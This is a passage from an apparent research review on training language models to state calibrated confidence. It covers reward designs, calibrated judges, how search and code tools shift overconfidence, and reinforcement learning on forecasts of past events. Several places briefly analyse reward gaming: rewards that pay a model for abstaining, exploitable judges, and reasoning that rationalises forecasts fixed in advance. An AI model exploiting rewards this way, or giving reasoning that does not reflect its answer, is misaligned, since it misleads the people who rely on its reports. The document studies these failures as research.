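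| Same prompts, retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Same prompts, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The full results for Llama 3 don't support Leng and colleagues' claim that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. The RLHF model had a lower ECE than the supervised model in nine of twelve comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high, as happened with RLVR. The damage is clearer in the third row, where the prompts asked for a confidence score and so gave the biased reward model something to act on. Accuracy and ECE there add up to almost 100%, so the model stated full confidence nearly every time, and its AUROC fell to chance.

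PPO-M retrains the reward model to favor high confidence on the response people preferred and low confidence on the one they rejected. With everything else the same, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) almost in half. The method needs no answer key because it relies on people's preferences, but this also means it ties confidence to approval rather than truth. If people prefer a well-written falsehood, the retrained reward model learns to favor high confidence in it.

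PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. Write R for the score of the answer with the confidence removed, A for a running average of such scores, and s for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is then

R + 2(R − A)(s − 0.5).

This is not a proper scoring rule. For any expected score, the reward is linear in s, so the best choice is always full confidence if the answer is likely to score above average and zero confidence if it isn't. At zero confidence the formula reduces to A, so the model gets an average reward however bad its answer is. After this fairly short training, the accuracy and ECE show no sign of the extreme confidence statements that this rule should encourage, or of the giving up that it might. The AUROC of 0.58 shows that the ECE fell mainly because the model stated less confidence overall, and that the model had become no better at telling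 which of its answers were wrong.

### A judge that reports its own doubt

Reward models trained on preferences produce scores that are useful only for comparing responses. The scores can be badly wrong if read as probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a well-known reward model whose scores implied that 90% of a set of answers were correct when 47% were. They propose a judge whose scores are well-calibrated probabilities.

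Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion weights, built by their company, FuturixAI. It reads a problem and a response, without seeing the answer key, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, which serves as the reward. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because such judges tend to favor an option because of its position. They then correct the probabilities with two numbers fitted to 1,024 answers of known correctness.

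They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics with five different arrangements and tested it on MATH500.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge of the same size | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because Qwen models have sometimes improved under rewards that carry no information. Here it made no significant difference, so the gains came from the information in the judges' rewards. The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key. During training its ECE was 0.074, against 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The average reward it gave never exceeded the small model's true accuracy, so the small model had not learned to exploit it in 100 steps.

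The evidence that calibration caused the judge's success is weaker. The 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is within the margin of error, and Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each arrangement only once. They acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak model. A judge with 15 times as many weights as the model can often solve the problem itself, which puts it in a much better position than a person who has three minutes to judge an answer about a long story.

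The judge's uncertainty also doesn't teach the trained model to express uncertainty. An answer that the judge considers 30% likely to be right gets a reward of 0.3, however sure the model sounds. The judge is instructed to count a missing answer as incorrect, so "I don't know" gets almost no reward, and the model has the same incentive to guess as it would with an answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the judge's calibration but not the trained model's. They also didn't try combining the judge with a reward for honest confidence, like RLCR, which could extend that method to questions without a stored answer.

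The judge was less well calibrated where it knew less. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right, and training on those problems alone raised accuracy on MATH500 to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key. On code, only 74% of the programs that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct. Another 100 labeled programs reduced the error, but the judge still can't detect the unusual input on which a program fails, because it reads the program without running it.

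## Comparisons of the same model with and without tools

Tools let a model run a program instead of only reading it, and look up facts it doesn't know. The results can correct an answer, but they might also change the model's confidence in an answer that is still wrong.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The first answered without tools. The second had the same weights but was given a prompt with instructions for using a tool. The third was trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics.

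The measure is each version's average stated confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong. Using the same questions matters because a more accurate version's remaining errors are on harder questions.

| Test | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search: accuracy, confidence when wrong* | | | |
| Natural Questions | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
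| HotpotQA | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| *Code interpreter: accuracy, confidence when wrong* | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

With search, the model got more questions right and became more confident in the answers it still got wrong. With a code interpreter, it became less confident in its wrong answers, though its confidence in them was still very high, at 0.868.

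### What the contrast can and cannot show

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search leads to "a marked deterioration in calibration", but their measure covers only wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the model without search got 15.5% right and stated about 88% confidence when it was wrong, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 0.72. The version trained to search had an expected calibration error of 0.53. On HotpotQA, the same rough comparison gives 0.67 without search and 0.70 with it. Search therefore seems to have improved overall calibration on Natural Questions and left it about the same on HotpotQA, even though the model stated higher confidence in its remaining wrong answers.

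The code results also look weaker on this comparison. On AIME 2024, prompting the model to use code lowered its confidence by five points, but its accuracy fell by eight, to about a third of its level without a tool, and its overconfidence grew slightly. Only the trained version was both more accurate and less confident when wrong.

A larger problem is that the two tools were tested on different tasks, the search engine on trivia and the code interpreter on competition problems, so the contrast could come from the tasks rather than the tools. The model's stated confidence without tools also differed between the tasks. On mathematics, its stated confidence in wrong answers was already 97%, which left almost no room for a rise.

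Training also complicates the comparison, because the third version has different weights from the second and no version was trained with the same reward but without a tool. Comparing the version without a tool to the one prompted to use a tool is a cleaner test of the tool itself. In that comparison, confidence in wrong answers rose by 0.02 and 0.05 with search and fell by 0.05 to 0.06 with code, so the directions hold but the effects are smaller.

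### Why a search seldom contradicts a model

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each tool returns when the model is wrong. Faulty code may stop with an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns pages, and these usually share words with the query whether or not they support the answer. A model searching for the year a bridge opened may find the year its construction was approved. They suggest that the model then becomes more confident because it has searched.

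A controlled experiment supports part of this explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two open eight-billion-parameter models either a passage containing the answer or the same passage with two others. Average confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful. Calibration worsened most when the extra passages backed a wrong answer, because confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone.

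Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples that followed rules for how to treat such passages. The fine-tuning lowered ECE by about 11 points on familiar data and 8 on other data. Under one rule, a model that sees contradictory passages should fall back on what it already knows. This suits questions about settled facts, but it would do harm when the facts have changed since the model's training and the new page is correct.

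Retrieved text also distorts the probabilities a model gives to its own words. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) studied five larger open models as they searched over many steps. Once a document is in the context, tokens copied from it are easy to predict, so they get high probabilities whether or not they answer the question. For one of the models, copied tokens were on average about 1.6 times as probable as others, and half of its attempts copied at least 93% of their content from retrieved documents. A confidence score built from these probabilities stayed at 87% of its peak even on questions where all eight attempts failed. The score still distinguished right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, but a simple count of how much of the answer's wording appeared in a retrieved document did better, at 0.91.

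Searches also have less to find when the correct response is "I don't know", because people seldom write pages about what isn't known. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, asked models unanswerable questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and classified the documents that the searches returned. Only 13 to 22% of the documents indicated that the question had no answer. When every retrieved document did so, models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more. When none did, they declined less than 20% of the time. The questions in the two groups differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

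### What a successful run leaves unchecked

Running code in an interpreter can reveal only a model's errors about what the code does. Suppose the task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that have some property, but the model's program also checks 1,000. The program runs without an error and returns the right count for a different question, so the model gets the same signal as it would from a correct program.

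Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, looked for a related error in seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They tested the models on 1,000 competition problems where code helps but an argument is still needed. With a code interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. On problems answered correctly, however, the solutions written with code left out slightly more of the reference solution's steps (48.8% against 46.2%). In a typical fault, a model checked many cases by computer and treated the pattern as proved.

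The results on reasoning quality are less one-sided than the averages suggest. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the solutions without tools in 52.4% of comparisons, but for Claude Opus 4 it preferred the solutions with tools in 58.6%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their results show what running code fails to check, but not whether it makes models overconfident.

### Larger and newer models

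The model in the pilot study had three billion weights, and results from larger models are more favorable to search. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 150 events traded on a prediction market. Each model forecast every event at five dates, both without web search and with search limited to pages from before that date. Search improved the overall Brier score of all ten models. Because the Brier score heavily penalizes confident errors, any extra overconfidence from searching must have hurt the scores less than the new information helped them.

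The benefit of search varied by subject. Search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and it worsened forecasts on politics for seven of the ten models. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search but fell far behind when it could search. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and each subject had only 30 events, so the differences between subjects are less certain than the overall gain.

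Search also reduces false claims in long answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version on FActScore, which asks for biographies, and found that 3.7% of its claims were false without browsing and 1.0% with it. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify how confident scientists are in scientific claims. Search raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, but the model can look up the scientists' confidence if they have published it, and the task doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

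Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models declined from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that fall came from one model with three billion weights, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average fell by only two or three points. This suggests that the harm is concentrated in weak models, although another model of the same size lost only about four points. Telling models in the prompt that they may decline raised the share they declined by about ten points and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

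A small experiment on Claude Opus 5, reported in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), comes closer to comparing both kinds of tool on one task. Bronder asked the model for the color code assigned to an invented item and allowed it to abstain. When a retrieved record gave a false code, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials. Four days later, it did so in 7 of 24. In a separate run, the model could also check the assignment with a reliable tool. It checked in all 96 trials and never gave a false code.

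Bronder doesn't treat this as a measured effect of the checking tool, because the runs also differed in their instructions. The tool also returned the right answer directly, which real code rarely does. The problem also occurred outside tool results. The model repeated a false code in all 60 trials when it appeared in ordinary text that the user had announced, and in 57 of 60 when it came as a tool result. The model had no other information about the invented items, so it was not strange for it to repeat the record.

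*The Civilization Framework* (2026) comes closest to replicating the pilot study, though it used a different model family and task. Confidence in wrong answers was higher when tools for running checks were removed, as Xuan and colleagues would predict. But the restriction also removed the tool for retrieving pages, which by their account should lower confidence, and the analysis was exploratory. The result is consistent with the pilot study but does not establish whether the type of tool is the cause.

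### Rewarding search agents for honest confidence

Training with a reward might correct a model's confidence if search doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train search agents, which rewards only a match with the stored answer. Xuan and colleagues made the reward also depend on the model's stated confidence, and trained three small models that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

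They started from RLCR, under which a model that always states 0% confidence gains nothing by being right. Their own formula keeps a margin between right and wrong answers. With q for the stated confidence, and β₁ and β₂ for positive weights,

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q².

A right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the model states. If the weights β₁ and β₂ both equal β, an answer with chance p of being right and stated confidence q scores p + β(p² − (q − p)²) on average, which is highest when q equals p. If β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 30% chance of being right gets its highest average score by stating about 18%.

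With equal weights, the formula gives one point for correctness, subtracts β/(1 + β) times the Brier penalty, and multiplies the result by 1 + β. The multiplication hardly matters, because the training algorithm rescales rewards. The margin therefore comes from making the Brier penalty smaller than the reward for being right. Xuan and colleagues also tested RLCR with a third of its usual penalty, which has a margin too, and its results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar to the formula's.

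| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy, ECE | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 43.1%, 0.53 | 27.4%, 0.70 | 34.8%, 0.61 |
| RLCR | 22.3%, 0.09 | 24.3%, 0.15 | 21.2%, 0.03 |
| RLCR with a third of the penalty | 44.5%, 0.31 | 28.5%, 0.33 | 35.8%, 0.20 |
| Margin reward | 45.5%, 0.30 | 29.2%, 0.29 | 36.6%, 0.19 |

RLCR gave the lowest ECE, but the model lost about half its correct answers on Natural Questions. On RLCR's own reward, accuracy minus the Brier score, the RLCR model scored 0.13 and the margin model 0.15. The reward therefore barely distinguished an agent that answers from one that mostly gives up and reports low confidence.

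The margin reward cut ECE by 43 to 69% without lowering accuracy, and the gain extended to SimpleQA-verified, which wasn't in the training data. But the model seems to have learned to judge its answers right or wrong more than to estimate probabilities. Its ECE and Brier score are almost identical on all three datasets, as happens when a model states only 0% or 100%. If it did, the published figures imply that it stated 100% on roughly a third of its wrong answers to Natural Questions. That is still much better than the model trained with right-or-wrong scoring, which stated close to 100% on nearly all of its wrong answers.

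Xuan and colleagues next let the trained agents use live web search. They report that these agents were better calibrated than ordinary search agents, with accuracy within a point of theirs in each case. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved for the smallest model (an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.66) but declined for Qwen3-4B (0.77 against 0.83). Live search also more than doubled the smallest model's accuracy on SimpleQA-verified, to 76%. Such an increase would reduce the calibration error of any model that is nearly always confident.

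The margin reward also improved the calibration of code agents, lowering ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. Even after calibration training, the agent with the verification tool was much more overconfident on AIME than the search agents were on factual questions. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the type of tool.

A separate group, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), didn't reproduce the margin reward's advantage over RLCR. In *DualStake*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B search agents and averaged results over eight question sets. Right-or-wrong training gave 37.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.52. The margin reward lowered ECE to 0.30 but also lowered accuracy to 33.5%, while RLCR lowered ECE to 0.19 and kept accuracy at 36.7%. Both groups found that a reward for honest confidence helps search agents, but they disagree about which formula lowers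 accuracy.

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a method that adjusts confidence after training had the lowest ECE, 0.15. On nearly every dataset, its Brier score was close to 0.25, the score a model gets by stating 50% confidence every time. Its ECE was low mainly because 50% isn't far from the agent's accuracy on several datasets, and its confidence scores would hardly help a user decide which answers to check.

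Xu and colleagues also asked agents for their confidence twice, once after the last search and again after the answer. The first rating had a lower expected calibration error, and experiments on the model's internal state suggested that the second rating largely repeated the first. An agent may therefore base its stated confidence mostly on what it found, with little further checking of the answer it wrote.

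### Rewarding agreement with evidence

A reward can also depend on whether the retrieved text supports what the model writes. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward for heart diagnoses based on hospital records and for American bar exam questions. A separate, fixed model estimated how likely each piece of evidence was to support or contradict the reasoning. The strongest result, for or against, became a score from 0 to 1. The reward was twice this score, plus up to one point for correctness and one for a valid format.

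With Llama 3.2 (3B), the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. With Llama 3.1 (8B), the share of correct legal answers that had support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. A doctor or lawyer can check a correct answer more easily when the reasons for it are in the record.

But the weights let support from the evidence make up for a wrong diagnosis. Excluding the format point, a wrong diagnosis that the evidence fully supports receives 2 points, the same as a correct one that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. A correct diagnosis that the evidence contradicts receives only 1. The reward therefore reliably favors correct diagnoses only when the evidence is sound and complete.

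Tamo and colleagues report a nearly fivefold drop in hallucination, but they count an error as a hallucination only if the evidence contradicts it. Before training, 11.6% of the smaller Llama model's diagnoses met that definition. Their published percentages imply that another 34% were wrong even though the checker found support for them, and the reward does little to discourage such errors. A patient's record and a legal passage chosen by experts are also better evidence than most web pages. If a page is false, an agent trained this way can earn most of the reward by repeating it accurately.

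## Training on forecasts scored by later events

A developer can train a model by asking it how likely an event is, finding out whether the event happened, and basing the reward on that. The reward then depends on what happened, such as who won an election, rather than on a web page's account of it, which could be wrong. The developer doesn't need an expert to write the answer, and the model can't earn reward by persuading a judge.

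Waiting for each event would make training very slow, so researchers mostly use events that have already happened, but after the model's cutoff, the date of the latest text it trained on. For example, the training text of a model with a June 2024 cutoff can't include the result of the American election of November 2024.

### How a past event becomes a test

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) pick a date after the model's cutoff and collect news articles published up to that date. A program uses the articles to write a yes-or-no question about something due to be settled within days or weeks. The model reads the same articles and states a probability. A second language model, which can see later news but not the forecast, then decides whether the event happened. A proper scoring rule computes the first model's reward from its probability and that decision.

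The score depends only on the number the model states, so a confident tone doesn't help. The model also can't bring about the event it forecasts, because the event is already over.

The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 of these questions using log loss, then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%, to 0.179, and its ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score only to 0.239 and didn't improve its ECE, so the gain didn't come from making forecasts less variable. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many weights had a Brier score of 0.211.

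### Trained forecasters against larger models

An earlier study from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, compared a trained model with a frontier model and a market. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and then on 100,000 more that a program generated. The model saw news headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the Brier score. The test used 1,265 later questions.

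| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The lead over o1 in accuracy is statistically significant but narrow, and combining seven forecasts probably helped. A version trained on only the first 10,000 questions, without combining forecasts, was about as accurate as o1 and clearly better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067.

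The researchers also simulated bets on Polymarket, where a share pays $1 if its event happens, so its price works as a probability. For every question, they simulated buying one share of the side priced below the model's forecast, at the latest price plus one cent for costs. The trained model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of about 12%, while o1's bets made a profit of $39.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money where the market is unsure. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. The untrained model also made a profit, although its forecasts were much worse than the market's. Some prices may have been out of date or some headlines misdated, so the profit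 is weaker evidence that training helped than the calibration figures are.

In March 2026 the forecasting company Mantic described a run with a bigger model in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service it had used. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Research agents gathered the background for each question before training began, and the model read the same summary each time it attempted a question. The model also had tools for describing several scenarios, each with its own timing, and a program calculated the probability from those scenarios.

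The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. On its scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 0. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of events asked about in the previous tournament that happened, scores 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what happened rose from about 65% to 69%.

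Training added 3 points instead of 7 when the model lacked the prepared research and tools, and its score never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model achieved with them. Rewarding accurate forecasts can teach a model to weigh evidence better, but the model still needs access to that evidence.

Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some concerned events later than those in the test. The test questions were new to the model, but it could have learned something about mid-2025 from training on events at the end of that year. The 2025 study by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this problem by placing every test forecast after the last training event.

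*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another open model, to make forecasts while letting it do its own research. The trained model scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from 2025 (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better). At August 2026 prices, a forecast cost about one cent with the small model and 24 cents with Claude. Training most reliably improved the model's calibration and how often it submitted a forecast. In one variant of the training without search or market prices, calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.103. The trained model also searched less, 2.25 times per question instead of 3.8, because it stopped repeating queries that had returned nothing.

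### What a single outcome can show

The outcome of an event can't establish that 70% was the right forecast in the way that an answer checker can establish that 17 is the right answer to a mathematics problem. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, therefore asks whether forecasting is a verifiable task at all, since part of the uncertainty about an event is pure chance, as in the roll of a die.

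Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, only 0.04 better than the 0.25 expected for an overconfident forecast of 0.9. The overconfident forecast scores 0.08 better when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and 0.32 worse when it doesn't. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it takes about 84 resolved questions for the average advantage of 0.04 to reach two standard errors.

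The same calculation works for other errors. If the true chance is p and the forecast is off by d, the number of questions needed is about

16p(1 − p)/d².

If a forecaster says 90% about coin flips, 25 questions are enough to reveal the 40-point error. It takes more than 1,300 questions to reveal a 5-point error, such as saying 75% when the true chance is 70%. Training on outcomes can therefore correct severe overconfidence fairly quickly but small errors only slowly. This may be why training on 5,120 questions helped Qwen3-32B so much, since it started with a calibration error of 0.22.

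In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to estimate, at individual plays in professional American football games, the chance that the team with the ball would win. When they scored each forecast against the game's result, training made calibration worse. They blame the noise in single results and the fact that training on the final number also made the model's reasoning incoherent. Plays from the same game also share one result, so a hundred forecasts from one game provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

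For each play, Singh and colleagues scored the forecast against the rate at which teams had won from similar situations in the past, rather than against the game's result. If the rate is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 loses nothing and a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.04, regardless of who wins. This keeps the expected advantage of honest forecasts but removes the noise of individual results. They also stopped the reward from changing the model's reasoning, in one version by having the model answer without reasoning. That version matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a frontier model without this training.

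The success is limited. A tabular estimator, which uses no language model, reached the same Brier score from the same information, so the training taught the model something that ordinary statistics could already supply. The averaged reward also requires many similar situations, such as the thousands of third downs in football with two minutes left. There are too few comparable cases to calculate how often Ukraine's parliament chooses a given prime minister from a position like the present one.

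Part of the trouble with single outcomes can come from the training algorithm rather than the events. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.08 better when the event happens and 0.32 worse when it doesn't, but the division turns either gap into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the other. Training then pushes toward 0.9 in seven cases out of ten and away from it in three, with equal force, so it favors overconfidence even though the original reward favors honest forecasts.

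Turtel, Franklin and colleagues observed this. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. Mantic and *Future-as-Label* also left out the division. In the 2025 study, however, the model trained without it sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. The researchers added penalties for both, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

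Events also test only the forecast, not the reasons given for it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalize what happened. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) found that removing an influential source from the prompt often changed a model's forecast but not its written reasoning, and that the forecasts were largely fixed before the reasoning began. If the same is true of models trained to forecast, a reward for the final number gives weak guidance about which sentences of the reasoning to strengthen. This may help explain the incoherent arguments in the football experiment.

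### Questions made from the news

Most betting questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a model with bad reasoning can get right half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on open questions instead, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and the probability that the name is right.

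A language model wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and a second one checked them. Of about 745,000 candidates, 60% failed the first check, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Over 40% of the questions that remained after selection contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. The team rewrote or discarded these, leaving 52,183 questions.

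Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, probably because it learned to look for answers leaked in the questions. Training helped once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version, makes this its main lesson.

Filtering does not remove every error. A model given the source article could answer about 95% of the training questions, which leaves up to 5% that may be faulty. If 5% of yes-or-no results were wrong at random, a certain event would appear to happen 95% of the time, and a forecast of 95% would earn the most reward. Such random errors only make a model too cautious near 0 and 100%. Consistent errors do more harm. If the program that settles questions regularly counts announced mergers as completed, training will reward the forecaster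 for making the same mistake.

Chandak and colleagues also compared rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone inflated the model's confidence so much that it would have scored better by always stating 0% confidence. With RLCR, the reward that combines correctness with a Brier penalty, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for a right answer cut this to about 4% and raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score. This is the margin reward that Xuan and colleagues used for search agents, with both weights set to 1. *DualStake* had found no such weakness in RLCR. The difficulty of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. Before training, a similar model got only about 19% of the open forecasting questions right, and RLCR rewards a right answer least when the model expects to be wrong.

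The finished model, which has eight billion weights, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 later questions from news outlets not used in training, though several larger models were still more accurate. Its forecasts up to 2028 also became somewhat more consistent with one another. The main text reports a 44% improvement on one measure of contradictions, but the results table reports 15%. However, the model's probabilities for an event happening and not happening fitted together less well than before training, with violations up by 46%, so forecasting can improve while beliefs become less coherent in a very basic way.

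### Does forecasting practice make a model more truthful elsewhere?

In an earlier workshop abstract, also titled *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the OpenForecaster team reported that the training reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions. The full paper makes the narrower claim that calibration improved on SimpleQA and on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. None of the three sets concerns the future. The paper shows the size of the improvement only in a chart.

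Better calibration doesn't by itself remove false answers. To make use of it, Chandak and colleagues suggest substituting "I do not know" for any answer that the model gives with less than 10% confidence. This would remove only the false answers that fall below the threshold, along with any correct answers below it.

The finding agrees with the transfer of calibration from mathematics to SimpleQA. Calibration learned from forecasting might transfer better, because forecasting questions, like many factual questions, are about people, places and institutions. Nobody has yet compared one copy of a model trained on forecasting with another trained on mathematics. Nor has anyone tested whether forecasting practice exposes false beliefs that the model holds confidently or only teaches it to notice when it is guessing.

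### How the future leaks into the past

A forecast about a past event is a fair test only if the model sees nothing from after the forecast date. News search engines are unreliable for this because publishers update articles after the original date and rankings reflect what later turned out to matter. Chandak and colleagues instead used monthly snapshots of the news and supplied only articles from at least a month before each event. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used a search service but had OpenAI's o3 flag test questions whose headlines contained information not yet known on the forecast date.

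The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a researcher in March collects questions about whether something will happen by December and keeps only those already settled, most will be cases where it happened. A model can then score well by answering yes whenever the deadline is far away. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

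A model's training cutoff can be uncertain. Alibaba has published no cutoff for its Qwen3 models, and asking the models for it usually yields October 2023 or June 2024. Chandak and colleagues trained on news from June 2023 to April 2025, so some of their questions may have tested memory. They accepted this risk in training and began the test in May 2025, after the models' release.

Repeating questions during training can also leak outcomes, because the model can memorize them from the first pass. Memorizing who became prime minister gives the model a true belief but doesn't make it better at forecasting. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, so they showed the model each question once, in date order. OpenForecaster was trained on its questions five times and still improved on new ones, perhaps because a name is harder to memorize from a reward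 than a yes-or-no answer.

### Delay and beliefs without a date

Training on past events removes the wait for outcomes, but forecasts can look ahead only as far as the time between the model's training cutoff and the present, usually a year or two. *Future-as-Label* used questions about events days or weeks ahead. A model with a cutoff of January 2025 can't learn from ten-year forecasts, because no ten-year forecast made after that date has come due. When a new model has a later cutoff, some of the old questions also stop working as forecasts, because their outcomes came before that cutoff and may be in the model's training data.

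Developers could train a model on questions that are still open and update it as the answers arrive. The survey describes a system, FutureWorld, that does this. *Future-as-Label* did not test this approach. Market prices are a faster substitute for outcomes because they move every day, but the survey notes that they also reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. Levy reports that a model with only 1.5 billion weights came closer to market probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. That is impressive for a model of its size, but it measures agreement with traders. A model rewarded for matching the market loses reward for being right when the market is wrong, much as a model trained on approval does when the people judging it are wrong.

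Later events don't directly test most of a model's beliefs. No election or company report will settle whether two drugs interact, what a treaty of 1648 provided, or which theorem implies another. Some of these beliefs still affect forecasts. A model that misunderstands how a parliament elects its prime minister will forecast those elections poorly, and training may correct the misunderstanding. But a wrong date for a medieval battle would have almost no effect on any forecast about next month.

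One could turn such beliefs into forecasts by asking what people will conclude later, for example whether a medical review due next year will find that a drug works. This widens the range of questions and rewards a model for anticipating changes in current opinion. But the score then depends on the reviewers' judgment instead of an event, so if the review repeats an old mistake, training rewards the model for predicting that mistake.

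### How far to scale it up

*Future-as-Label* presents the passage of time as a free source of supervision that could extend verifiable rewards from mathematics and code to decisions in the open world. Several arguments support doing this on a much larger scale. A program can cheaply write new questions from each day's news. OpenForesight, the question set used to train OpenForecaster, cost about $3,000 to create. Events can also show that experts were wrong, which neither an answer key nor a user's approval can do. An assistant that predicts consequences well should also give better advice about a job offer or a loan.

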